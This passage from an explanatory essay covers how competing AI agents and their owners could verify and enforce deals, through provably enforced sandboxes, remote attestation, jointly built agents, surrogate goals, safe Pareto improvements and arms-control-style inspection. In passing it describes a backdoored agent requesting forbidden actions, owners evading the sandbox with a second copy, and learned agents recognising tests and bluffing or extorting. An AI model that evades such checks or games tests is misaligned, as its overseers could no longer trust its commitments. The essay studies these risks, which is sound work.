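Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer to rely on the signature. A host that extracted the chip's secret key could sign a false report, so A and B should not keep the machine in either company's server room.

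### What remains to be trusted

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the start of the contract to its end, whatever the agent is and whatever it requests. They also checked the theory in Lean. The agent can be a network of any size, and if a hidden trigger makes it request something forbidden, the Airlock still refuses. Each proof covers only the effects of a single request, so nobody needs to prove anything about the network's weights.

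The theorem makes several assumptions about everything other than the agent's intentions:

- The proof checker accepts only correct proofs, and the machine runs the Airlock as published.
- The models of the tools include everything the tools might do.
- The Airlock's records match the outside world.
- The clauses capture what the parties meant.
- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

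Agreeing on the right clauses may be the hardest part. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates to match. A hotel could also write its description to get a higher rating from the AI model that evaluates it. Engineers can check the tools once and reuse them in many contracts, but each pair of opponents has to choose its own clauses.

Ciliberto and colleagues also have not tested whether agents can find the necessary proofs quickly enough, and with little enough computation, to be useful. Their theory covers one agent under one contract, and they leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper. A stand-down agreement involves two agents, and neither owner would want its own agent limited before the other's. If each contract took effect only after the other, neither would take effect. One solution is for both to take effect once a third party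 holds both signatures and both deposits.

### A promise to do nothing

In the running contest, the main clause would limit A's total commitments to 1. Before each payment, A's agent would have to prove that its spending so far, plus the most this payment could cost, is at most 1. The proof takes one line of arithmetic, and a bank card with a limit of 1 would also enforce the clause.

Formal proofs are more useful when the deal is more complicated. Suppose A may spend freely on improving its own bid but may not attack B's. The owners could appoint an AI model to decide which documents count as attacks, but A would then have a reason to disguise its objections to B's bid.

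An agent can also satisfy the clause by making no requests. But A's owner could have a second copy spend 8 outside the Airlock. The Airlock would correctly record that its own agent spent 1 and return the deposit. The Airlock's isolation covers that agent and any process it starts, but not what the owner does elsewhere.

The theorem is still true, but B wanted A's company to stop fighting, and the contract limited only one agent's payments. The travel contract has no such gap for the passport, because the Airlock holds it, so no other agent the agency runs could send it to anyone.

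The arrangement doesn't keep everything secret, either. Both parties can read the Airlock's log, which contains every accepted request. A's reasoning stays private, but B might learn about A's bid from what A pays for. The owners could limit this by recording amounts without descriptions. If A's agent runs on an outside company's model, that company also receives whatever the agent sends to the model.

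### What the boundary can enclose

Restricting one agent is not enough if its owner can use others, but the owners can sometimes restrict access to the means of fighting instead. Suppose the government office accepts objections only if they carry the bidder's digital signature. If the Airlock holds A's signing key, no copy, subcontractor or lobbyist can file an objection in A's name. Ciliberto and colleagues use the same method for payments. The method works only if the outside service rejects anything without the proper authorization, and it would not stop A's owner from paying for a hostile newspaper campaign, which requires no signature.

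This approach suits contests that take place entirely on one platform. If two companies compete only by bidding for advertising space in one online auction, the platform's operator sees every bid and can enforce a limit on each company, provided it knows which accounts belong to each. Limits are much harder to enforce when the parties can pursue their dispute in courts, newspapers and private meetings.

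Even an incomplete boundary reduces the fine needed to deter cheating. Suppose effort outside it costs A's owner four times as much as effort inside, perhaps because discreet lobbyists are expensive. A then does best in a breach by raising its total effort to 4, which brings it 67 instead of 81, so its gain from cheating falls from 32 to 18. If one breach in ten comes to light, a fine above 180 is enough to deter A, compared with 320 before. If outside effort costs 25 times as much as inside effort, A gains nothing by cheating and the owners need no fine.

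The owners could also agree to split the value of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each owner deposits 50 with the third party, and the winner's deposit goes to the loser. Each ends up with 50, before subtracting what it spent, so neither has any reason to spend more than it must, openly or in secret. The third party only has to know who won, which is usually public, so it doesn't need to monitor the agents' copies or delegates.

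This works only if both sides value the prize at about 100 in money. The donors who disagreed about gun control could not compensate each other so easily. A still has a reason to fight if winning is worth 300 to it. A's owner might also enter a second company in the competition, let it win and owe nothing.

In a public tender, competition law in most countries would treat this payment between bidders as bid rigging, because the government loses the benefit of competition. Two companies suing each other over a sum of money could legally make a similar deal. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that binding commitments can help people coordinate to harm others, and suggest that some contracts should need extra approval before an Airlock enforces them.

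### An agent that both sides build

A and B could also stop being opponents by handing everything over to a new agent that they build together. Wei Dai (2008) proposed this in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, which compared AI agents with two corporations. Merging avoids some of the costs of bargaining and enforcement that trade requires, but the managers of the merged company may pursue their own interests. Dai thought that AI agents could avoid this problem by building a successor that pursues a weighted average of their goals. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates Dai's LessWrong post on the subject, *An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation*, to 31 July 2009.

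Each side can watch the new agent being built, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing agent is running. That is plausible if the new agent is a short program that spends 1 on each bid. If it is a trained network, the two sides have to watch its training, which is difficult. Either way, they must also make sure that nobody changes the agent later. Running it on a machine that supports remote attestation might help with this.

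Each side must also check that the other has handed over its resources. If B openly refuses, the new agent can fight on A's behalf, as the mediator would. A hidden reserve is more dangerous, and building the new agent together doesn't reveal it. If A secretly keeps 8 and spends it on its own bid, it gains as much as it would from a second copy outside the Airlock.

The new agent's goal must also be chosen carefully. Suppose it maximises the average of the two companies' payoffs. Spending 1 on each bid gives an average of 49. Spending 1 on A's bid and dropping B's gives A 99 and B nothing, an average of 49.5. The agent would therefore drop one of the bids, even though the company that lost out would have got 25 by fighting. Both owners should accept this plan only if a fair lottery chooses which bid to drop, so that each can expect 49.5.

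Agents with different beliefs may refuse to merge even if they want the same thing. Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) gives an example in which two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3, and trying a combination costs a dollar that each could use elsewhere for a value of 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree on what it is. Separately, each would try its own guess and expect 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a chance of about 45%, making an attempt worth only 1.35. It would use the money elsewhere instead, so both AIs would expect to do worse by merging.

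In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out how a jointly built machine must act if no other policy is to be better for both of its makers. It must judge how well an action serves each maker by that maker's own beliefs, and over time give more weight to the maker whose beliefs predict events better. Such a machine could try both combinations, as the two AIs would have done separately.

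To agree on terms, each side may have to reveal plans or weaknesses, which the other side could exploit if the talks failed. *Agenda*, which proposes infrastructure for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, suggests a "negotiation box" to prevent this. Each side would send in an AI delegate it trusts, and the delegates would bargain in a secure environment. In 1904 such a box might have let Japan prove its strength to Russia without giving away its plan of attack. But each side would have to be sure that only the agreed terms could leave the box.

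Dai also considered agents that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals. They could all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. Dai expected larger and larger groups to form this way, but wondered who would do the checking once only two groups were left. A chip that both groups trusted could do part of the checking, but someone outside both groups would have to make it.

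## What stops an agent from exaggerating its opposition?

A deposit, an Airlock or a jointly built agent can hold A and B to the terms they agree on, but those terms depend on what each side would get without a deal. Ord calls that outcome the default. Each party rejects any trade it considers worse than its default, so B must offer more when A's default looks better.

A can lie about its baseline, which earned it an extra 4.17 in the earlier example. It can also actually make itself a stronger opponent before the talks begin. Suppose the two sides split equally whatever they gain by standing down, with a payment if necessary. If they are evenly matched, each gets 25 by fighting and 49 by agreeing. If A first buys equipment that halves its cost of effort, fighting would bring A 44.44 and B 11.11. The equal split then gives B 32.58 and A 65.92, which is almost 17 more than A would have got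 without the equipment, even though A hardly uses it after agreeing.

B can buy the same equipment. If it costs 10, each side does better by buying it, whatever the other does. Both then bargain from equal positions again, and each ends up with 39.50 instead of 49, even though neither has lied.

An agent that doesn't oppose B can also start opposing it in order to be paid to stop. In Ord's and Kaufman's examples, people start eating meat for this reason. Ord compares the problem to insurance, which makes people less careful because someone else will pay for the damage.

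### Concession or extortion?

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement of a harmful action that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking. In the paper's example, Alice tells Bob that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If Alice is a competitor who would have run the advertisements anyway, Bob gets a real concession when she agrees to drop them, but if she thought of them only as a way to make him leave, she is extorting him.

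An agent can compete and make a threat at the same time. Suppose A would normally spend 25 on the contract but announces that it will spend 50 unless B pays it. If A did spend 50, B's best reply would be to spend 20.71. B would end up with 8.58 instead of 25, and A with 20.71 instead of 25. A's first 25 is ordinary competition, but the other 25 is a threat, because A would be hurting itself in order to hurt B.

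But if A would have spent 50 because it valued the contract itself, spending less would be a real concession. B can tell the two cases apart only if it knows what A would have done if nobody had been willing to pay.

B could adopt a policy of never giving in to extortion, which would remove the reason to threaten it. But B does worse under this policy if it refuses opponents who would really have fought. Suppose A offers to stand down and B doesn't know whether A is sincere or bluffing. B gets 49 if it accepts. If it refuses, it gets 25 against a sincere opponent and 99 against a bluffer, assuming it sees what A does in time to respond. B should therefore accept if it thinks A is at least 68% likely to be sincere.

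### Putting money down first

Repledge, the site for cancelling out political donations, had a partial safeguard against bluffing. According to Ord, its users would have handed over their money before the site matched it. Donors who pretended to support a party risked their money going to that party.

A bluffer who would have spent nothing on the election and given 25 to Oxfam can instead pledge the 25 to one of the parties and name Oxfam as the alternative charity. If a supporter of the other party has pledged 25 and also named Oxfam, the charity gets 50. If there is no match, the party gets 25 and Oxfam gets nothing. Compared with a direct donation, Oxfam gets 25 more with a match and 25 less without one. Bluffing therefore increases the amount Oxfam can expect to receive whenever a match is more likely than not.

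A bluffer on a large site can improve the odds of being matched by joining the smaller side. Suppose sincere donors have pledged $1 million to one party and $600,000 to the other. Bluffers can add up to $400,000 to the smaller side and have every dollar matched, and each dollar they add reduces the surplus that the larger party receives. The site could make bluffing riskier by keeping the totals secret until pledging closes, so bluffers would have to guess which side is smaller.

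Secrecy helps much less when there are only two opponents. If A knows that B intends to fight for the contract, A can be almost certain that B will match its pledge. A deposit is therefore a poor way to tell sincere opponents from bluffers when each side knows who the other is.

The operator could restore the risk with a lottery that cancels only 49% of matched pledges and sends the rest to the causes their donors declared. Bluffers would then lose a little on average, even against a known opponent. Sincere donors would still do better than without the site, because an uncancelled pledge goes where they meant to send it anyway, but they would get only about half of the possible gain.

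Ord suggests that users could also state an exchange rate. A donor might offer up to $6,000 and agree to cancel each dollar against $0.80 pledged to the other side. This would account for differences in how well the charities use money, but it would give sincere donors another number to misstate. They would have some reason to be honest, since the site would leave the donors who demanded the most favorable rates unmatched.

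### Showing evidence only to those who show theirs

If A could prove its costs and its budget, B wouldn't have to take its word for them. Economists have found that in many settings, parties that can prove such facts all end up revealing them. The strongest party shows its evidence, so everyone assumes that those who stay silent are weaker. The next strongest then has a reason to show its evidence too, and so on down to the weakest.

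DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example of a war in which this doesn't happen. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing its army would learn which. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from one on the wrong place, so it won't attack on a guess. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers a share of the disputed territory that is too small for a strong country 2 to accept, and the two go to war.

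DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure could avoid this war. Each side submits a commitment device with two rules, one for its action and one for whether to reveal its private information. Both rules depend on which device the other side has submitted. If both have submitted the agreed devices, each reveals its information and carries out the deal that fits the facts. If one side submits anything else, the other reveals nothing to it and punishes it. Country 2 could then admit inspectors safely, because it would do so only if country 1's device ruled out the sneak attack.

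DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any outcome the players could reach together, as long as each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it and withheld their private information. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, for devices that could not disclose information, covered only deals in which no player would gain by lying about its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that condition because they assume that a player can withhold a fact but cannot fake one.

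In the contest, an agent whose effort really costs half as much could prove this to B and get its 65.92 without fighting. An ordinary agent making the same claim couldn't prove it, so it would get ordinary terms.

The theorem also assumes that the devices do what their rules say and that the players start with the same estimates of how likely each fact is. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough, or good enough at making commitments, to use such devices. They also describe a version for programs that simulate each other, based on Oesterheld's. In that version, a program's code may contain secrets its owner wants to protect, so they suggest something like the negotiation box, which would delete its contents if a copy of an agent inside tried to send out anything another agent had refused to disclose.

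Disclosure stops A from lying about facts, but A can still change the facts to get better terms. For example, A could buy new equipment, and inspectors would confirm that it is real. Inspectors can also check an army more easily than they can check what A would have done without a deal. If A is a trained network, nobody can yet read such plans reliably from its weights.

### The race to commit first

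Even if both sides know all the facts, each can try to get better terms by making a demand that it cannot withdraw. Suppose A and B are negotiating their odds of winning, and each demands either 60% or 40%. If one demands 60% and the other 40%, each spends 1 and a lottery with those odds picks the winner. If both demand 40%, the odds are even. If both demand 60%, they fight.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B demands 60% | B demands 40% |
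|---|---|---|
| A demands 60% | 25, 25 | 59, 39 |
| A demands 40% | 39, 59 | 49, 49 |

Game theorists call this Chicken. Each side wants to hold out if the other will give way, but would rather give way than have both hold out. If B can see that A can't back down, B does best to accept 39.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes in its research agenda how this can go wrong. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60%, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. In the contest, they would then fight and get 25 each, although either would have settled for 39 if it had seen the other's commitment in time.

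An agent could add a clause that cancels its demand if the other side turns out to have made the same one. The Center doubts that this would always solve the problem, because the agent might leave the clause out if it expects its opponent to see it and exploit it by making a high demand.

Being able to read each other's code isn't enough to prevent such clashes either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. The owners have different favourite times, but both would rather meet at a third time than not meet at all. Each owner thinks the other will probably submit a program that gives way to a stubborn one, so both submit stubborn programs and there is no meeting.

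An agent that expects its opponent to give way expects 59, so it will turn down an even split that gives it 49. An agent that doesn't expect this may pretend that it does, so agents can exaggerate their confidence as well as their strength. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that players in Chicken might claim to expect their own favourite outcome whatever they believe.

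### Keeping the demands and reducing the damage

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were, so nobody has to establish what would have happened without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, which considers people who have representatives play a game for them. They asked whether the people could jointly change their representatives' instructions in a way certain to benefit everyone, even if nobody could predict how the representatives would play.

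In simulated conflict, for example, the agents make the same demands as before, but if the talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory. They instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

In the contest, A and B could agree that if both demand 60%, they will each spend 1 and hold a lottery with even odds. Each would then get an average of 49 from a clash instead of 25, and the other three outcomes would stay the same. If their demands don't change, the agreement can't lower either agent's expected payoff.

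But their demands probably would change. When a clash means a real fight, A should demand 60% only if it thinks B is less than about 42% likely to do the same. When a clash means a lottery, each agent does better by demanding 60%, whatever the other does. If B would have given way when a clash meant a fight, A now gets 49 instead of 59. A therefore has a reason to refuse the lottery, even though it makes clashes much less damaging.

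The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses a condition called participation independence, which would remove this worry. An agent satisfies it if it makes the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part in the safe Pareto improvement. If B would demand 40% from an opponent that insisted on real fights, it must also demand 40% from A. A then loses nothing by taking part, because B bargains no harder than it otherwise would.

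Some researchers think that another condition, foreknowledge independence, is important. An agent satisfies it if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known in advance that its opponent would not take part. Suppose B's owner writes a program that demands 60% from everybody, but would have written 40% without the prospect of a lottery. The program has participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. A can check participation independence by reading the program. Foreknowledge independence depends on what B's owner would have written in other circumstances, which isn't in the code, so A again faces the problem of counterfactual trust. The Center says it is not yet clear exactly why agents would need this condition.

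### When would both sides agree to this?

DiGiovanni and colleagues studied when owners would choose to take part. They considered programs that can renegotiate. Each starts from a default program containing its owner's original demands. If the opponent can renegotiate too, the program works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both sides propose the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

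An owner provably never expects to end up worse off by making its program willing to renegotiate, provided the owner is certain that no opponent will treat the program more harshly for this. Each program can offer a set of acceptable outcomes, and the programs choose one from the overlap, so they don't have to agree on a single improvement in advance.

Under similar assumptions, each side is also willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee both sides a minimum payoff. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody doing worse, and the minimum is the lowest payoff a side could get in any efficient outcome. In the table, this is 39. After a clash, A and B could each spend 11 instead of 25, for a payoff of 50 − 11 = 39 each. A can safely offer this because B gets no more than it would have got by giving way, so B doesn't gain by holding out.

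The guarantee helps only when fighting is worse than giving in, and that depends on what the sides can demand. If either could demand the whole prize, the lowest efficient payoff would be about zero, less than the 25 that each gets from a real fight.

The result also requires more verification than an ordinary program equilibrium, because each agent must be able to check how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. B needs to know, for example, that A's program would have made the same demand of an opponent that refused to renegotiate. Otherwise, A could demand more after noticing that B is willing to renegotiate. B can check this if A's program is short enough to analyse. If A is a learned agent, B can only test it on a limited number of made-up opponents, and A may recognise the tests.

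The Center on Long-Term Risk lists other weak points. An opponent that refuses to take part might bargain harder against any agent that does, because it expects that agent to suffer less if bargaining fails. The theorem assumes that owners submit their programs at the same time, and the Center is still checking whether the result holds when one side moves first. The Center also thinks the published program needs reworking, because its unconditional offer of the minimum payoff encourages opponents to bargain more aggressively.

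### Selling the right to the savings

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid changing the incentives by keeping a clash exactly as bad for A and B as before. Under their scheme, A and B would write down their demands in the contest and reveal them at the same moment. If both have written 60%, they stand down anyway and hold a lottery with even odds, which leaves them with an average of 98 between them. Each keeps 25, as if they had fought, and they give the other 48 to an outsider.

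Before they write anything down, A and B sell the right to receive that 48. Its price depends on how likely a clash is. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each demands 60% five times in twelve, so they clash about 17% of the time. A buyer who expected this would pay up to 8.33 for the right. A and B would get 4.17 each and keep it whatever happened. This raises every entry in the table by the same amount, so neither has any new reason to demand 60%.

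The sale must not affect how A and B play, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the buyer cannot influence A or B and that neither learns the price until afterwards. A and B must also make no other commitments before the sale, since such commitments could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The scheme works only if both sides can pay in something they value, such as money.

An advantage of this scheme is that B doesn't have to know how A thinks. An earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), studied safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises others can check by watching what the players do. In one example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free sea route. They write down whether they would send their navies or make a diplomatic claim, then carry out the agreed consequences of what they wrote. Courts and contracts can enforce promises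 of this kind. B still has to find out whether A's copies and delegates are spending more than 1, but it doesn't need to know what A would have done without the scheme.

Agents may still disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each of several game sizes. Letting the players pay each other made such improvements much more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make choosing between improvements a harder bargaining problem, because each side could try to claim more of the gain.

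### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to know whether some safe Pareto improvements can work without verified counterfactuals. Its main candidate is the surrogate goal, an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that opponents will threaten to do something harmless instead. In the example of Alice and Bob, Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on hostile advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money. She is as likely as before to get what she wants, but if Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

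If A threatens to spend 50 on the contract, a surrogate goal for B's agent could leave neither side worse off. A could instead threaten to burn 4.29 and otherwise compete as usual. Carrying out that threat would leave A with 20.71, the same as carrying out the original one, but B would get 25 instead of 8.58. Since A would be indifferent between the two threats, the Center proposes making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so that opponents prefer to threaten that.

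An agent with a surrogate goal still has something to lose if a threat goes wrong, so it has no reason to make more reckless demands. If its owner leaves all the bargaining to it, an opponent might only need to verify that the owner changed the agent's goal. The Center presents this as an open research question. The order of events may also matter, because an owner who sets the demands before adding the surrogate goal already expects to be safe when setting them.

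Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on LLM agents from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote 101 scenarios with two versions of each threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version it threatens to spread damaging rumours, and in the other it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted the agent to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary one before it had a surrogate goal.

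Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked badly. Training GPT-3.5 further worked much better, and so did a procedure that used three calls to a model. The first call checked for a surrogate threat, the second rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and the third responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the agents' decisions by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The prompt alone changed them by more than 10 points when the models couldn't reason in writing first.

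These agents could only give in or refuse. In a longer dispute they could also fight back, such as by running their own advertisements, but it is less clear how they would fight back against burning money. The tests measured how the agents behaved, not whether an opponent would believe that the goal was real. B's owner could quickly remove the three-call procedure, and verifying a goal trained into a network poses the same difficulties as verifying any other intention.

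Surrogate goals also work only against threats. If A sincerely wants the contract, it has no reason to burn money, because that doesn't help it win. And because B's agent gives in to surrogate threats as often as to ordinary ones, A has as much reason as before to make threats.

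## What can arms-control inspection contribute?

Arms-control treaties limit things that inspectors or satellites can count, such as warships, tanks and missile silos. Rival states seldom try to verify each other's goals. The count may match only loosely what the parties care about. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026, counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead, according to *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for checking nuclear limits by satellite. Nobody had to judge why a country kept its bombers. Inspectors can check such a limit, like a ceiling on what A and B spend, without knowing anyone's baseline.

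Arms-control agreements are rare, even though countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating alone can't explain this. States can always let each other inspect, and with enough monitoring each side would quickly catch the other cheating, whatever its intentions. Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is that inspectors also see things a state has good reason to hide.

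### Warships, nuclear tests and missile factories

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore had no inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed them, because a factory making civilian planes could soon switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections, partly because it had let some of its stocks of war material run dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have revealed how poorly equipped it was to do so.

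Negotiators faced a similar problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' estimates, and both governments knew that inspectors could spy. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

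The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, included inspections. American negotiators first proposed access to almost any missile facility at any time, until their government decided that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later proposed watching a single factory, with a sensor at the exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but not how the permitted missiles worked. American inspectors spent about two decades outside the factory at Votkinsk, under this treaty and a later one, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the risk of detection was high enough.

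### When inspection exposes too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an inspection agreement must give the inspecting side a good enough chance of catching a violation without revealing so much that it would rather use the information in a fight than keep the deal. If catching violations requires more openness than that limit allows, no agreement is possible. The model has one side that can arm and one that inspects, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

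The contest between A and B can be used to quantify the second requirement. Suppose B inspects A and learns where A's bid is weak. As long as both stand down, B files no objections, so the odds stay even and each side gets 49. But if they go back to fighting, B can aim its objections better, so each unit it spends counts for more than one of A's. If each unit counts double, B gets 44.44 from a fight and A gets 11.11. If it counts triple, B gets 56.25, which is more than 49, so B would do better to end the deal and fight. B breaks even when each of its units counts for about 2.33 of A's.

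Inspecting A makes B harder to trust even before that point. With a twofold advantage, B loses only 4.56 a round if the deal ends, instead of 24, so it has much less reason to keep its own promise.

In the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff from the office that had concealed the weapons. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide. B could make the same mistake if A refuses an inspection to protect its bid.

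Coe and Vaynman support their theory with documents from three periods, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This is good evidence that the trade-off is common, but weaker evidence that it was decisive each time, since these negotiations also had other obstacles.

A third party can ease the problem by inspecting and reporting only whether a violation occurred. Both sides have to trust that the third party will report violations and that the other side hasn't infiltrated it. Software might do this better than a person, because both sides can read the program beforehand and confirm that it will output only a verdict. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the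 data.

That trial relied on confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that keeps data secret while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because nobody designed it to withstand a determined great power. Two companies competing for a contract worth 100 are closer to the commercial case.

B's questions may also need protection. If B asks the program to search A's files for any mention of a particular flaw in B's bid, A learns that the flaw exists. Harack points out another reason to keep tests secret: a party that knows the test can prepare to pass it without following the rule behind it.

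Even a program that reports very little can reveal sensitive information over time. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports on a laboratory's computing could reveal the timing of its experiments, especially when combined with other sources. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating, but it also lets them infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected side may respond by sharing less, which leaves more doubt and leads the other side to demand more access. In the contest, a weekly total of A's spending could reveal when A is about to submit its bid. The owners could reduce this leak by reporting only whether the total is under the ceiling.

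### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, but some weapons are much easier to limit than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two conditions. The first is whether an observer can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see. They classified 24 technologies by both conditions and compared them with the record of negotiations.

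| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships, aircraft: treaties with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft: almost no treaties |

They call the last combination a "dead zone". Spacecraft entered it during the 1970s, when the same vehicle could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. In talks about banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said it wasn't a weapon but couldn't find an acceptable way to prove it.

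The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and it still has no standing verification regime. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. He adds that talks on a verification regime also failed for political reasons, including disputes over export controls and biological defence research. The dead zone contains only five technologies, so the pattern is only suggestive.

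Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone, and A's agent meets both conditions poorly. Suppose the deal lets A improve its own bid but not attack B's. The agent might read the same regulations and study the same prices for either purpose, so B could tell them apart only by examining the work closely. The same model may also be writing A's software, answering its customers and preparing bids for other contracts. An inspector who looked closely enough to find an attack on B would see that other work too.

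A could improve both conditions by changing how it works. A treaty to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. Soviet missiles and space rockets had once used the same boosters and similar launch pads, but by the late 1960s the missiles were going into underground silos. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, A could help by doing all its work on the contract in a separate system, with its own accounts and its own copy of the model. B could then inspect that system without seeing A's other business, though it would still have to find out whether A was working on the contract anywhere else.

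### How much detection is enough?

An inspection doesn't have to catch every breach if the parties will meet again. Suppose A and B compete for a similar contract every month and inspect each other after each one. If either catches the other cheating, both fight in every later round. Let w be the weight an agent puts on the next round compared with this one. w is lower if the agent is impatient or thinks there may not be a next round.

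As before, A gains 22.15 now by cheating and loses 24 in each later round if B catches it. Those losses are worth 24w + 24w² + 24w³ and so on, which adds up to 24w/(1 − w). If B catches a breach with probability q, A does better to keep the deal when q times that sum is at least 22.15, so

q ≥ 22.15(1 − w) / (24w).

B has to catch only about 10% of breaches when w is 0.9, but 92% when w is 0.5. If w is below about 0.48, even catching every breach is not enough.

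A's most profitable breach is to spend 9, not 25. This gains A 32, so B has to catch a larger share of breaches of that size. A looser agreement needs less monitoring. If each side may spend up to 12.5, A's best breach is to spend 22.86, which gains it only 4.29. A also loses less if it is caught, because fighting is only 12.5 a round worse than the deal, but the smaller gain from a breach matters more.

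| Weight on the next round | Ceiling of 1, cheat spends 25 | Ceiling of 1, cheat spends 9 | Ceiling of 12.5, cheat spends 22.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 57% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 92% | No rate is enough | 34% |

Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons. A treaty that allows a country a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than one that allows none, because a few secret warheads matter much less when a hundred are allowed. Inspection would be easier for A and B too, but they would save only 12.5 each instead of 24.

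To put the 1963 dispute in these terms, suppose seismographs record 30 suspicious tremors a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. They would find the test 10% of the time with three inspections and 23% with seven. Either could be enough to deter a government that gained little from a test and cared about keeping the treaty, but neither would deter one that gained a lot.

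### False alarms and decisive breaches

Honest agents also suffer when a check makes mistakes. Let f be the chance in each round that a false alarm ends the deal although both sides have kept it, and let q now be the chance that the deal ends if A cheats. Because an honest agent can expect the deal to end sooner, it has less to lose by cheating. The condition becomes

q − f ≥ 22.15(1 − w + wf) / (24w).

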